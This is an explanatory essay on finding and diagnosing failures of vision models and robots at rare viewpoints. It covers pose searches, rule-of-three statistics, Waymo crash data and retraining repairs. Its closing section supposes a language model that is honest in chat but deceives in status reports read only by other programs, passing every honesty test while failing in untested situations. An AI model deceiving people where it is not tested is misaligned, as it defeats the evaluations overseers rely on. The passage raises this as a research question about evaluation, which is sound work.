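For many inputs, such as chest X-rays, evaluators have no renderer that can rotate the subject. They can instead look for what a model's errors on a labelled test set have in common. Researchers call this slice discovery, where a slice is a group of examples that share some property.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses three steps to find and describe groups of images that a model gets wrong. First, a network trained on images and their descriptions turns each test image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content lie close together. Next, a clustering method groups images that are close together and have similar true labels and predictions, which separates clusters of errors from clusters of successes. Finally, because the network places text in the same space as images, the method can find the phrase closest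 to each group. An evaluator testing bus pictures would hope to find a phrase like "a bus on its side".

To test how often this works, the researchers set up 1,235 test cases in which they knew the weak slice in advance. Some slices were rare in training, making up 1 to 10% of their class. In others, the model could rely on a misleading clue, as the collapsed-lung classifier did with chest drains. In the rest, the training labels contained extra mistakes. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the exact name in 35% of cases.

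The method misses most weaknesses even when they are known to be there, so an empty result is not good evidence that a model has none. It also cannot find a failure that the test set does not contain. If no test photograph shows an overturned bus, there are no errors on overturned buses to group. The method also depends on the network that places the images. If that network puts overturned buses next to upright ones, the clustering may never separate them. Of the three kinds of weakness, only the rare slices are coverage gaps, so finding a slice doesn't show that data were missing.

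### Searches against newer models

Recent searches test vision-language models and robots, and some need little input. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, begin with one photograph. Their system cuts out the object, fills in the background, guesses the object's 3D shape, turns it, and blends it back in. Each picture takes about 0.28 hours on one graphics processor, much less than ViewFool needs, but the system invents most of the object's far side. The search could easily settle on distorted pictures that nobody would recognise, so it also rewards pictures that a separate model rates as natural.

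In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) search over the rotation of objects on a simulated robot's table. They give a rotation a higher score the further the robot's movements depart from its usual ones, and add a large bonus if the task fails. The bonus matters because a robot can move differently and still succeed.

Both studies report results for random turns as well as searched ones. The table puts them beside ViewFool's.

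| Study | Model | Errors, ordinary input | Errors, random poses | Errors, searched poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 19% | 54% | 89% |
| Ruan and colleagues | OpenCLIP, naming objects | 2% | 37% | 46% |
| Ruan and colleagues | GPT-4o, answering questions | 25% | 44% | 49% |
| Liu and colleagues | π0.5, robot tasks | 4% | 35% | 86% |

The random column better shows how common failures are within the range tested, and the last column shows how bad the worst region is. The two are very different for the robot model π0.5 because its failures were concentrated in particular orientations. On one set of tasks, widening the searched region tenfold cut the failure rate from 98% to 18%. Some of these failures may have little to do with vision, though, since an object at an awkward angle can be harder for any robot to grasp.

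Random turns caused most of GPT-4o's drop in performance, and the search added only about 5 points. Ruan and colleagues could not use GPT-4o's internals, so they searched for poses that caused errors in a different network and then tried them on GPT-4o. Pose may not explain all of the drop from random turns either, because the ordinary pictures were untouched photographs, while the turned ones had gone through every step of cutting, guessing and blending. The pictures from the search averaged only about 2.5 out of 5 for realism, even with the reward for naturalness.

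Their physical test showed that the weakness was real, but it suggests that the generated pictures made it look about twice as large. They chose 12 everyday objects that OpenCLIP always named correctly in ordinary photographs. Its accuracy was 0% on the generated pictures of the bad poses and 51.3% when the researchers filmed the real objects in those poses.

A search can also vary the question and leave the picture alone. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, trained one model to write questions about ordinary photographs that another model would get wrong. The questioner earned a reward only if the question was valid, the answer was wrong, and the question differed from earlier successes:

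reward = variety × validity × (1 − correctness) − penalty for an invalid question

A third model scores validity and correctness as either 0 or 1. With the full reward, the target model got 47.6% of the valid questions wrong, compared with 32.2% when the questioner was untrained. Without the variety term, the error rate rose to 66.7%, but the questioner had found a few weak spots and kept asking about them in the same form, such as "How many...", covering 108 skills instead of 126. The higher error rate therefore reflected a worse search. The variety term serves the same purpose as entropy in ViewFool.

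The judging is less reliable than in a pose search, where the evaluator knows what the object is because they put it in the picture. When Jain and colleagues had people check the final results, they agreed with the automatic judge 80% of the time on validity and 75% of the time on whether the answer was wrong. The overall comparison can still hold despite that much disagreement, but an evaluator shouldn't report any single failure without checking it. The target models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), and the largest made the fewest errors.

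### When to accept a failure

A search produces far more failures than anyone can investigate, and many are not worth investigating. An evaluator should check three things before reporting a failure as a capability hole.

1. **People can recognise the view.** Show the picture, without the answer, to several people who have as long as they like. The people tested by Ollikka and colleagues could do this for nearly every rotated object when choosing between two names, so it is not an unreasonable standard. Abbas and Deny give a useful pair of examples. Their best network mistook a hammerhead shark for another shark when its head was hidden, as a person would. It also mistook a cannon turned by 90 degrees for a harp, which a person would not. Only the cannon counts. If people say "car" and the required label is "jeep", the label is too narrow for the view.

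2. **The view occurs in use.** Look for a photograph, an accident report or a recording from the place where the system will work. Trucks do end up on their sides across motorways, but few cars will ever face a bus standing on its nose. Alcorn and colleagues worked backwards from 150 photographs on the internet that Inception-v3 had misnamed, and rendered the same objects in the same poses. Where the photograph looked unlike ImageNet's, the network also misnamed 98.3% of the renders. A rare view can still be worth reporting if a mistake there could kill someone, but the report should say how rare it is.

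3. **The failure repeats with a real camera.** Put a real object in the pose, or a scale model if it is a bus, and photograph it from slightly different positions, on different days and preferably with a second object of the same kind. Photograph it in an ordinary pose under the same conditions too. If the model fails on both, the lighting or the object may be to blame, and if it fails on neither, the search probably found a flaw in the renderer.

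## How much testing is enough

When a search or a set of random tests finds no failures, the evaluator still has to work out how large a hole it could have missed.

### Hitting a hole by chance

Suppose a classifier misnames a bus in one orientation and in every orientation within 20 degrees of it. The hole then contains everything that a single turn of up to 20 degrees from its centre can reach. The share of all orientations within an angle t of a given one is:

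share = (t − sin t) ÷ π

A hole that covers every orientation within a turn of t radians from its center fills (t − sin t)/π of the space of orientations. The formula comes from counting the orientations that lie a turn of exactly φ from the center. That number is proportional to 1 − cos φ, which is close to zero for small turns and greatest at 180 degrees. Adding it up from 0 to t gives t − sin t, and dividing by π makes the share 100% when t is 180 degrees. For a 20-degree hole, t is 0.349, and the share is about 0.22%.

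Each random view misses the hole with probability 1 − share, so n views all miss it with probability (1 − share)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, that probability has to fall to 5%, which gives:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − share)

| Radius of the hole | Share of orientations | Random views needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.75% | 398 |
| 20° | 0.22% | 1,335 |
| 10° | 0.028% | about 10,600 |
| 5° | 0.0035% | about 85,000 |

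Halving the radius multiplies the number of views needed by eight, because the hole shrinks in three dimensions. A directed search therefore takes less work than random sampling when holes are small. These numbers are for one object and assume that the model fails on every view in the hole. If it fails there only at dusk, and the evaluator picks one of three light levels at random, the evaluator needs about 4,000 views instead of 1,335.

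The views must also be spread evenly over the orientations. If the evaluator instead draws yaw, pitch and roll each uniformly, a hole around a bus on its roof gets only about 64% as many views as it would under an even spread, and finding it takes about 2,100 views.

A turntable test is far worse. Twelve views of an upright bus, 30 degrees apart, all lie on one circle in the space of orientations. A bus on its side is 90 degrees from that circle, so the test misses a hole centred there whether its radius is 10 or 20 degrees. If the hole's centre could be anywhere, 12 turntable views have at most a 2.7% chance of hitting a hole with a 20-degree radius, about the same as 12 random views. Unlimited turntable views would raise that chance to only 3.0%, while 1,335 random views would raise it to 95%.

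### What zero failures show

The same equation works in reverse. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, n random tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this to 5% and solve for p:

p ≈ −ln 0.05 ÷ n = 2.996 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is 1% after 300 clean tests and 0.1% after 3,000. The 95% means that if the true rate were at or above the limit, n tests in a row without a failure would happen at most one time in twenty. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ n.

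The rule applies to any pass-or-fail test, including tests for rare behaviour in language models. It also means that passing a small test set proves little, since a classifier that gets all 50 of a category's ImageNet validation pictures right could still fail on almost 6% of such pictures.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which is how far the cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. Cars that do sometimes kill people need much longer tests:

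| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The last row allows a 20% chance of missing a real improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, at least for deaths. The distances depend heavily on how safe the cars are. If the cars halved the death rate, about 1.1 billion miles would be enough to show an improvement.

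### What has changed since 2016

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, nearly the distance in the first row, but with paying passengers on board. It says this is still too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance.

For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, the company's figures imply about 3, where human drivers would have had about 58. That is strong evidence for the cities as a whole. The results for individual cities vary in strength, even though Waymo lists a 100% reduction for each of the three below:

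| City | Miles driven | Serious crashes | Upper limit per million miles (rule of three) | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles result is convincing, but the Austin result is only barely convincing. In Atlanta, average human drivers would have had a 15% chance of driving the same distance without a serious crash, so the lack of serious crashes there is weak evidence by itself.

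In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, a researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its miles. Nobody would build one without many precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to people's existing confidence. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and otherwise expect it to equal the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be 96% sure. From the rule of three alone, they could conclude only that the rate is below 3 per 100 million miles, almost three times the human rate.

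This objection is fair, but it depends on the 90% starting figure. Engineers who started at 50% would reach only 73%. An evaluator needs to see evidence for the starting figure before accepting it, which could include coverage counts and pose searches.

Companies also spread the risk over time by starting with a small fleet and enlarging it if no surprises occur, which *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes as common practice. This limits the harm from an undiscovered hole, but a small fleet is also unlikely to encounter a rare view. The software also changes as the fleet grows. The rule of three strictly applies only to one unchanging system, but Waymo pools miles from many software releases because analyzing each release separately would weaken the statistics.

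### Estimating what nobody has met yet

An evaluator with a log of inputs from the place of use can estimate how many future inputs will fall in cells missing from the log. Suppose 120 of 10,000 logged inputs are the only ones in their cells. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, is:

chance that the next input falls in a new cell ≈ cells seen exactly once ÷ inputs logged = 120 ÷ 10,000 = 1.2%

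This works because the same inputs could have arrived in a different order. Any of those 120 would have opened a new cell if it had come last, and none of the other 9,880 would have. A randomly chosen last input therefore has a 1.2% chance of opening a new cell, and the next input has almost the same chance.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought the method to software testing from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many animals belong to species they have not yet caught. He ran a fuzzer, a program that feeds random variations of files to other software to try to crash it, on a library that reads JPEG images. Each route through the library's code counted as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had followed 447 routes exactly once, so the chance of a new route on the next input was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was about 0.8 in a million. The library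 had not crashed, and any crash would have counted as a new species, so the chance of a crash on the next input was also at most about 0.8 in a million. Testers call this remaining chance of failure the residual risk.

An image model's failure rate can be higher than 1.2%, because that figure covers only the unseen cells. In a cell that has been tested, the model can get one picture right and the next one wrong. In the 120 cells with a single input, one correct answer is almost no evidence about other pictures in the cell.

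A related formula estimates how many cells are still unseen:

unseen cells ≈ (cells seen once)² ÷ (2 × cells seen twice)

Estimates of the total number of routes are less dependable than estimates of the share of future inputs that will take a new route. In the JPEG test, the estimated total was about 6,370 routes after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24, but the fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of a week. At 24 hours the test looked 98% complete when it was at most 94% or 95% complete. The share of future inputs is also more useful to an evaluator, because a thousand unseen cells matter little if the system almost never encounters them.

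### Where the assumptions fail

All three calculations need inputs drawn at random from the range the conclusion covers. Testing on evenly spread orientations supports a claim about orientations in general, but not about traffic, where almost every bus is upright. Similarly, testing on a log from Phoenix supports a claim only about Phoenix.

The Good–Turing estimate doesn't hold for inputs from a directed search, because each result influences the next choice. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. The chance of finding a particular error rises as the search goes on, so they developed new estimators for it. An evaluator should leave failures found by a pose search out of the Good–Turing count and use a separate random sample.

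Inputs that come in groups also distort the count. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) deals with this problem in software, where one new route can reach many pieces of code at once. The usual estimate counts each piece as a separate discovery, so it is too high. Video has the opposite problem. A car may record one overturned truck in 30 frames, which makes the cell look familiar even though the car has met it only once. Counting encounters instead of frames avoids this.

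The evaluator also has to define the cells before looking at the log, because the estimate depends on them. Merging the 120 rare cells into one called "other" would reduce the estimate from 1.2% to zero, and making the cells so narrow that no two inputs share one would raise it to 100%.

None of these methods can reveal a hole on an axis that nobody listed. If every test render shows dry daylight, a million random orientations will not expose a failure in rain, and a Good–Turing count cannot register rain as new if the cells are not divided by weather. The rule of three does better with tests drawn from real use, because unlisted conditions then appear as often as they do on the road, but it covers only the conditions where the system has been running. Waymo notes that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so its record provides no evidence about snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026)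 point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

### Reporting the mean, the worst cell or the risk

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles in four cities from 2021 through 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, versus 4.06 for human drivers. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) adds that in Austin the cars had a higher crash rate than human drivers. For deciding whether to allow the cars in Austin, the second result matters more than the first.

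Reporting the worst cell prevents a good average from hiding a bad result, but the worst score may be low only by chance. Suppose the cells are 36 views, a classifier is 98% accurate on each, and the evaluator tests each view with 50 pictures. There is a 95% chance that at least one view will score 94% or lower, even though all the views are equally hard. The evaluator should therefore retest the worst cell with new pictures before reporting it, and state how many tests each cell had.

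The worst cell may also reflect something other than the system's errors. Among the crash types for which Waymo reports injuries, the reduction is smallest for rear-end collisions, at 48%, compared with 96% at intersections. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the rear-end collisions include those in which human drivers hit its cars from behind.

Neither the mean nor the worst cell takes account of how much harm a failure does. A severity-weighted risk does, by multiplying three numbers for each cell and adding up the results:

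risk = sum over cells of (share of encounters × failure rate × harm per failure)

The table uses invented figures for a car's camera, with the harm of an ordinary failure set at 1.

| Cell | Share of encounters | Failure rate | Harm per failure | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright vehicle, by day | 90% | 0.5% | 1 | 0.0045 |
| Upright vehicle, at dusk | 9.99% | 2% | 1 | 0.0020 |
| Vehicle on its side across the road | 0.01% | 100% | 1,000 | 0.1000 |

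The mean failure rate is 0.66%. Eliminating every failure in the last cell would lower it only to 0.65%, but would remove 94% of the risk. Eliminating every daytime failure would cut the mean by about two-thirds, but the risk by only 4%. A developer who tries to lower the mean will therefore work on daytime failures instead of the last cell, where most of the risk is.

The weighted figure depends on inputs that are least certain for the rarest cells. If a failure on the overturned vehicle did 100 times the harm of an ordinary one instead of 1,000 times, that cell's share of the risk would fall from 94% to 61%. An evaluator who reports the risk should also publish each cell's share and harm weight, so that others can substitute their own weights.

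## Finding the cause of a failure and checking the repair

Missing training data is only one possible reason a model fails in a rare cell, and each reason calls for a different repair. Adding photographs of overturned buses will not help if the fault is in the prompt. The table lists the main possible causes, roughly from easiest to hardest to test.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
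|---|---|---|
| Prompt or interface | Send the same picture with other wording or through another interface | The failure disappears |
| Unknown object | Show the object at many rotations | The model fails at all of them |
| Too little information in the view | Show the picture to people with unlimited time | They cannot name the object either |
| Fragility | Run the same search in a cell with plenty of training data | Failures are just as easy to find there |
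| Information present but unused | Train a simple classifier on the model's internal numbers | It beats the model's own answers |
| Missing data | Add the missing views, retrain, and test on new objects | The failure rate falls sharply |

Several causes can contribute to a failure at once. The first four tests need only the model's answers, so an outside evaluator can run them on a closed model, but the last two require access to its internals or its training. An outsider can therefore rule out some rival explanations but can seldom confirm that data were missing.

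### The prompt and the object

The eye-chart study shows why the interface is the first thing to check, since Claude misread the chart of upward Es in a chat window but not through the API.

Scoring errors can also cause low scores. *Rotated, but How Far?* checked for formatting errors in three models that scored only 60% to 65% at telling whether an object had turned. The scoring program could read all their answers, so formatting had not lowered the scores. This check would not catch a badly worded question, so an evaluator should also try a second wording.

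Objaverse introduces a large collection of 3D models. To distinguish a bad angle from an unknown object, it compares a vision model's accuracy at a random rotation with the share of objects the vision model names correctly in at least one of 12 rotations. If the vision model names a forklift correctly at one rotation and fails at the other eleven, it can recognise forklifts and the angle is the problem. If it fails at all twelve, it may not know the object, or the 3D model may be a poor likeness.

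Twelve attempts also give a model twelve chances to guess correctly. A model guessing at random would get at least one right for 1.2% of objects if there were 1,000 equally likely labels, but for 72% if there were ten. The comparison therefore needs a long list of labels.

### Views that show too little

A painting seen exactly from the side is a thin line, and no amount of training data would reveal what it depicts. Vision researchers call this an accidental view, because the camera happens to line up with the object in a way that hides its shape. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, tried to separate such views from those that are merely unusual. They ran pictures of objects from many sides through nine image networks and measured how much each network's output changed when the camera moved slightly:

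instability of a view = average distance between the network's output for that view and its outputs for neighbouring views

They called the highest 3% of scores unstable and sorted those views into two groups by similarity. One group consisted largely of accidental views, and the other mostly of unusual ones. CLIP, one of the nine networks, did much worse on the accidental views:

| Pictures | Stable views | Unusual views | Accidental views |
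|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered household objects (correct label in the top five) | 68.7% | 42.6% | 3.0% |
| Real objects on video (correct label first) | 78.6% | 68.5% | 48.4% |

The nine networks agreed moderately on which views were accidental. On average, two networks shared 52% of the views that either one classed as accidental, but only 12% for unusual views. We would expect this if every network fails on a painting seen side-on, while the difficulty of an unusual view depends on each network's training data.

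The evidence about unusual views is weaker because nobody checked whether they were rare in the training data. That group was all the other unstable views, including blurred pictures in the videos. The sorting was also imperfect. On 2,000 views that a person had labelled as accidental or not, the networks' groupings matched the labels 78% of the time on average.

Networks can share errors that people do not make, so an evaluator should still ask people to name the object from the same view. If people cannot name it either, the view may still be dangerous, because a car has to avoid an obstacle whether or not anyone can name it. In that case, the repair is to add a second camera or have the car slow down until the view improves.

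### Fragility where nothing seems to be missing

A failure at an odd angle may be one of the scattered errors that a network makes at every angle. Madan and colleagues studied such errors within the training distribution and showed how common they are. They rendered 440 objects in 11 categories, with 1,000 pictures of each. Every object had the same plain material and background, so the networks could not rely on colour or scenery. The camera's direction and tilt varied over the whole range, so training included upside-down views as much as upright ones.

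The table shows the share of correctly classified pictures for which the search found an error nearby, within the range used in training. The average change is a percentage of the full range.

| Network | Errors from moving the camera | Average change | Errors from changing the light | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| Network designed to tolerate sideways shifts | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
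| ViT, a transformer | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |

Ordinary errors plotted by camera position and tilt showed no clear clusters, even among upside-down views. Networks trained on web photographs, however, do much worse on unusual orientations than on upright ones. The contrast suggests that uneven data can produce large holes, but a single failing pose is weak evidence of one, because a search that finds a misclassified overturned bus might have found a misclassified upright one just as quickly.

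An evaluator should therefore run the same search, with the same number of attempts, in a well-covered cell. Comparing random views from the two cells also helps. If data are missing, the model should fail across much of the rare cell, whereas fragility alone should produce scattered errors in both.

The coverage was even but sparse, though. Each picture varied in at least 21 numbers, ten for the camera and 11 for each light. Splitting every range in half would give about two million cells, but each object had only 1,000 pictures. Nearly all combinations of camera and light were therefore missing, although every camera angle was covered.

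More data might therefore fix this fragility, but the amount could be impractical. Madan and colleagues tested this on a much simpler problem, training networks to separate two groups of random points. The networks were over 99% accurate, but until the training set became very large, the search could still find an error near almost every correctly classified point. Describing each point with 100 numbers instead of 20 multiplied the data needed by almost 100. With 500 numbers, even 10 million training points were not enough.

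Adding 20,000 of the errors to 100,000 training points did not help, and the search still succeeded every time. Even with enough data, the outcome depended on the random starting values used in training. One network resisted most searches, but when the researchers retrained it from different starting values, the search succeeded 99% of the time. A repair that works in one training run may therefore fail in the next, so a developer should repeat the training before relying on the repair.

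### Information that the model does not use

A vision-language model can also fail because its answer does not use information that an earlier stage extracted from the picture. *Rotated, but How Far?* provides the clearest evidence. Its benchmark, OR-Bench, has 2,109 questions about 73 objects filmed on a turntable. The 12 models tested could usually tell whether an object had turned (87.8%) but did little better than guessing when asked which of three ranges the turn fell into (40.5%).

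When three open models had to choose the exact angle from nine options, they picked 0, 90 or 180 degrees 91.8% to 99.6% of the time, although these were correct in only a third of cases. When they had to write the number themselves, they gave one of these three angles 97.1% to 100% of the time. They still chose them at least 97.5% of the time with the pictures removed, so the preference does not come from the pictures. The preference was weaker in GPT-5.4, which chose these angles 68.9% of the time.

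The researchers used probes to find out whether the models had the missing information. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input. The researchers ran pairs of pictures through each model, recorded the numbers at one stage, and fitted weights that turned them into "small", "medium" or "large", leaving the model itself unchanged. A linear probe can only multiply the numbers by weights and add them up, so if it succeeds on new objects, the information was already in the model in an accessible form.

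The researchers put probes and models on the same scale, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect:

adjusted score = 100 × (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

At the last stage before the answer, probes for the three ranges scored 15.4 to 31.5, which was 17 to 19 points above the models' own answers. A score of 31.5 corresponds to an accuracy of about 54%, so the information was far from complete. For exact angles, the probes outscored the models by at most 1.4 points, which suggests that fine detail was largely missing or hard to read.

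These probes had an advantage because they had been trained on the benchmark's questions and the models had not. In a fairer test, the researchers trained the probes on a different set of images. The probes still beat all three models, though the margin varied from 3.7 to 22.8 points.

The repair, called RotationCue, uses the same idea. A small added network reads the model's internal numbers, estimates how far the object has turned, and puts the estimate into the prompt as text. The researchers trained it on other collections and compared it with several alternatives. These are the results for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B:

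| Version | Average over the eight OR-Bench tasks |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 46.8% |
| With an estimate taken from a different question | 44.4% |
| Retrained on rotation questions | 51.2% |
| With RotationCue | 58.0% |
| With the true answer in place of the estimate | 65.3% |

The second row shows that extra text alone does not help. Retraining the model helped less than RotationCue and lowered its score on a separate test of spatial reasoning by 8 points, while RotationCue left that score almost unchanged. But unused information explains only part of the failure. RotationCue also learned from pictures with known angles, so it added some training of its own. Even with the true range in the prompt, the model got about a third of the answers wrong.

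A developer could use a probe in the same way for an overturned bus. If the probe distinguishes "bus" from the other labels on images the model misclassifies, the developer should look at how the model produces its answer before collecting more photographs.

### Adding the missing views

The strongest test of whether a coverage gap caused a failure is to fill the gap. The developer adds the missing views, retrains the model, and tests it on objects not used in the repair. A second model should get the same number of extra pictures from familiar angles, to check whether any extra training would have helped.

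Alcorn and colleagues tried an early version of this test. For each of their 30 objects, they took 1,300 pictures in poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence, added them to the ImageNet photographs, and trained another classifier, AlexNet. They then tested it on random poses of those objects and of seven new objects from the same categories.

| Objects | Errors before | Errors after |
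|---|---|---|
| Used in the retraining | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| New | 99.81% | 89.2% |

The network had learned to recognise particular 3D models in strange poses, but little of this carried over to a different jeep or bus. Anyone who retested only the first group would have wrongly concluded that the problem was almost solved.

The repair was too narrow for this result to rule out missing poses as the explanation. It used one object per category, so the network could not learn what overturned buses have in common. The researchers also gave the added pictures 30 labels of their own. They suggest that the network may have used the plain grey background to separate these pictures from photographs, and then needed only enough detail to tell 30 objects apart.

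*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that alternates between searching for regions of viewpoints that the current network gets wrong and training the network on pictures from those regions mixed with ordinary photographs. Because the network tends to fail from similar angles on objects of the same category, the method also takes viewpoints that caused errors with one sofa and tries them on another. The study used ten objects in each of 100 categories, with 90% of the objects for training and the rest for validation.

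They compared this with adding pictures from common or random viewpoints. The table shows accuracy on bad viewpoints found by the search.

| Added pictures | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 29.1% |
| Common viewpoints | 19.3% | 46.5% |
| Random viewpoints | 33.5% | 67.3% |
| Bad viewpoints found by search | 59.6% | 83.1% |

The second row is the control that Alcorn and colleagues lacked. Some of the gain came from training on rendered objects, whatever the viewpoint, but random viewpoints helped more than common ones, and bad viewpoints helped most. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs hardly changed. This is good evidence that missing views caused many of the failures on rendered objects.

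The gains were much smaller on most other collections. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4% on ObjectNet's photographs of household objects and from 64.7% to 66.0% on CO3D, a set of videos filmed around real objects. Perhaps what the network learned from renders did not carry over to photographs, or perhaps these collections contain few of the worst angles. Testing the network on photographs of new objects in the failing poses would distinguish between the two explanations.

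Ruan and colleagues also report that one transformer's accuracy rose from 11.8% to 75.5% on a larger set of bad viewpoints. They built that set from all 1,000 objects, including those used in training, so it is a weaker test of accuracy on new objects.

### Robots trained with more cameras

Robot studies offer a cleaner test, because researchers can show the same moment from two cameras while the correct movement stays the same. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, reset a simulator to moments from recorded demonstrations and rendered each from the usual camera and a moved one. This gave them 338,575 pairs of pictures. They trained the model π0.5 on these pairs, and in one version added a penalty when the two pictures led to different movements:

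training error = error on the correct movement + 0.1 × (difference between the two predicted movements)²

They blanked out the wrist camera throughout, so the robot could not succeed by ignoring the main one.

| Training | Usual camera | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|
| Usual camera only | 91.1% | 16.8% |
| Pairs | 93.6% | 79.8% |
| Pairs with the penalty | 94.2% | 87.2% |
| Penalty applied to mismatched pairs | 50.8% | 25.8% |

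Adding the missing views removed most of this model's failures, which is strong evidence that their absence was the main cause. The last row shows that the penalty helps only when both pictures show the same moment. But the moved cameras in the test came from the same range as those in training, so the result shows that the developers filled a known gap, not that the robot can cope with any camera.

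Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding part of the camera range from training. The penalty still helped beyond the trained range when the camera moved around the scene, changed distance or rotated, but it hurt performance when the camera moved higher. In both training runs, models trained with a camera raised by 8 degrees did worse at 15 degrees with the penalty than without it. A repair therefore has to pass a separate test for each kind of camera movement.

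On a real robot trained with three cameras, the version without the penalty succeeded in 80 of 90 attempts from the trained camera positions, and the version with it succeeded in 79. From three new positions, there were 48 successes without the penalty and 67 with it. Retesting only from the trained positions would not have shown this difference.

Few laboratories can film every demonstration from hundreds of positions. In *InfiNoVA*, Gottam, Rueckert and Dave (2026) filmed a small robot arm with five cameras, reconstructed the scene in 3D at each moment, and rendered it from new positions. The table shows average success on four tasks.

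| Training | Camera position in the test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original camera | Original | 65.3% |
| Original camera | Random | 7.5% |
| Views generated from single pictures | Random | 7.5% |
| Views from the 3D reconstruction | Random | 40.5% |

The third row shows that having many views is not enough. The system that generated them sometimes erased the cube the robot was supposed to pick up, or added a second one. Each picture kept its original movement label, so the robot learned to reach for objects that were not in the picture. Developers should have people check a sample of synthetic views before training on them.

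On one task, Gottam and colleagues also trained on all five real cameras without synthetic views. Success from random positions was 24%, compared with 6% for one camera and 40% for the reconstructed views. Part of the difference between 24% and 40% may come from longer training, since every version made the same number of passes through its data and the synthetic set was much larger. The best version recovered only a little over half of the success lost by moving the camera.

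### What to do with a failing cell

1. Repeat the test with different wording and through the interface that customers will use. If the failure disappears, repair the prompt or the interface.
2. Show the picture to several people without a time limit. If they cannot name the object, record the view as uninformative and consider another sensor.
3. Show the model the same object at 12 or more rotations. If it fails at all of them, treat the object as unknown before blaming the angle.
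4. Measure the failure rate on random views in the failing cell and in a well-covered one, then run the same search in both. If the results are similar, suspect fragility, and do not expect a few more pictures to cure it.
5. If the model's internals are available, fit a probe on some objects and test it on others. If it clearly beats the model's answers, try to repair the step from internal numbers to answer.
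6. Count the cell in the training data, if possible. If it is nearly empty, retrain with the missing views of many different objects, and train a control with as many extra familiar views.
7. Test both versions on new objects, on real photographs and on neighbouring cells that the repair did not cover. Check that accuracy on ordinary views has not fallen, and run a fresh search against the repaired model. If the new views help much more than the familiar ones, missing data were probably a cause.
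8. If retraining is impossible, report the hole, the causes that the tests ruled out and those that remain.

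## Whether the dispositions of language models have unseen angles

No set of training photographs shows a bus in every pose, and no developer can train a language model's honesty in every kind of conversation. A model may have learned to admit its mistakes to a person in a chat window without ever doing so in a status report that only another program will read. The status report is then an unseen angle of its honesty, a kind of situation absent from the training meant to instil the disposition. The case for expecting hidden failures there rests on three premises:

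1. Developers train a disposition in a limited range of situations.
2. The disposition does not reliably extend to situations unlike those.
3. Tests tend to resemble the training situations, so they leave out the same ones.

If all three are true, a model can pass every honesty test and still deceive people in situations nobody tested. But good conduct might carry over to new situations as easily as a classifier recognises a ball from a new side. Tests that differ enough from the model's training would also expose a gap before release.

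### Honesty in schoolchildren

Psychologists have argued for almost a century about whether people who are honest in one situation are also honest in others. We usually expect them to be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* points out that we would hardly call someone honest if she told her friends the truth but consistently lied to her parents and teachers.

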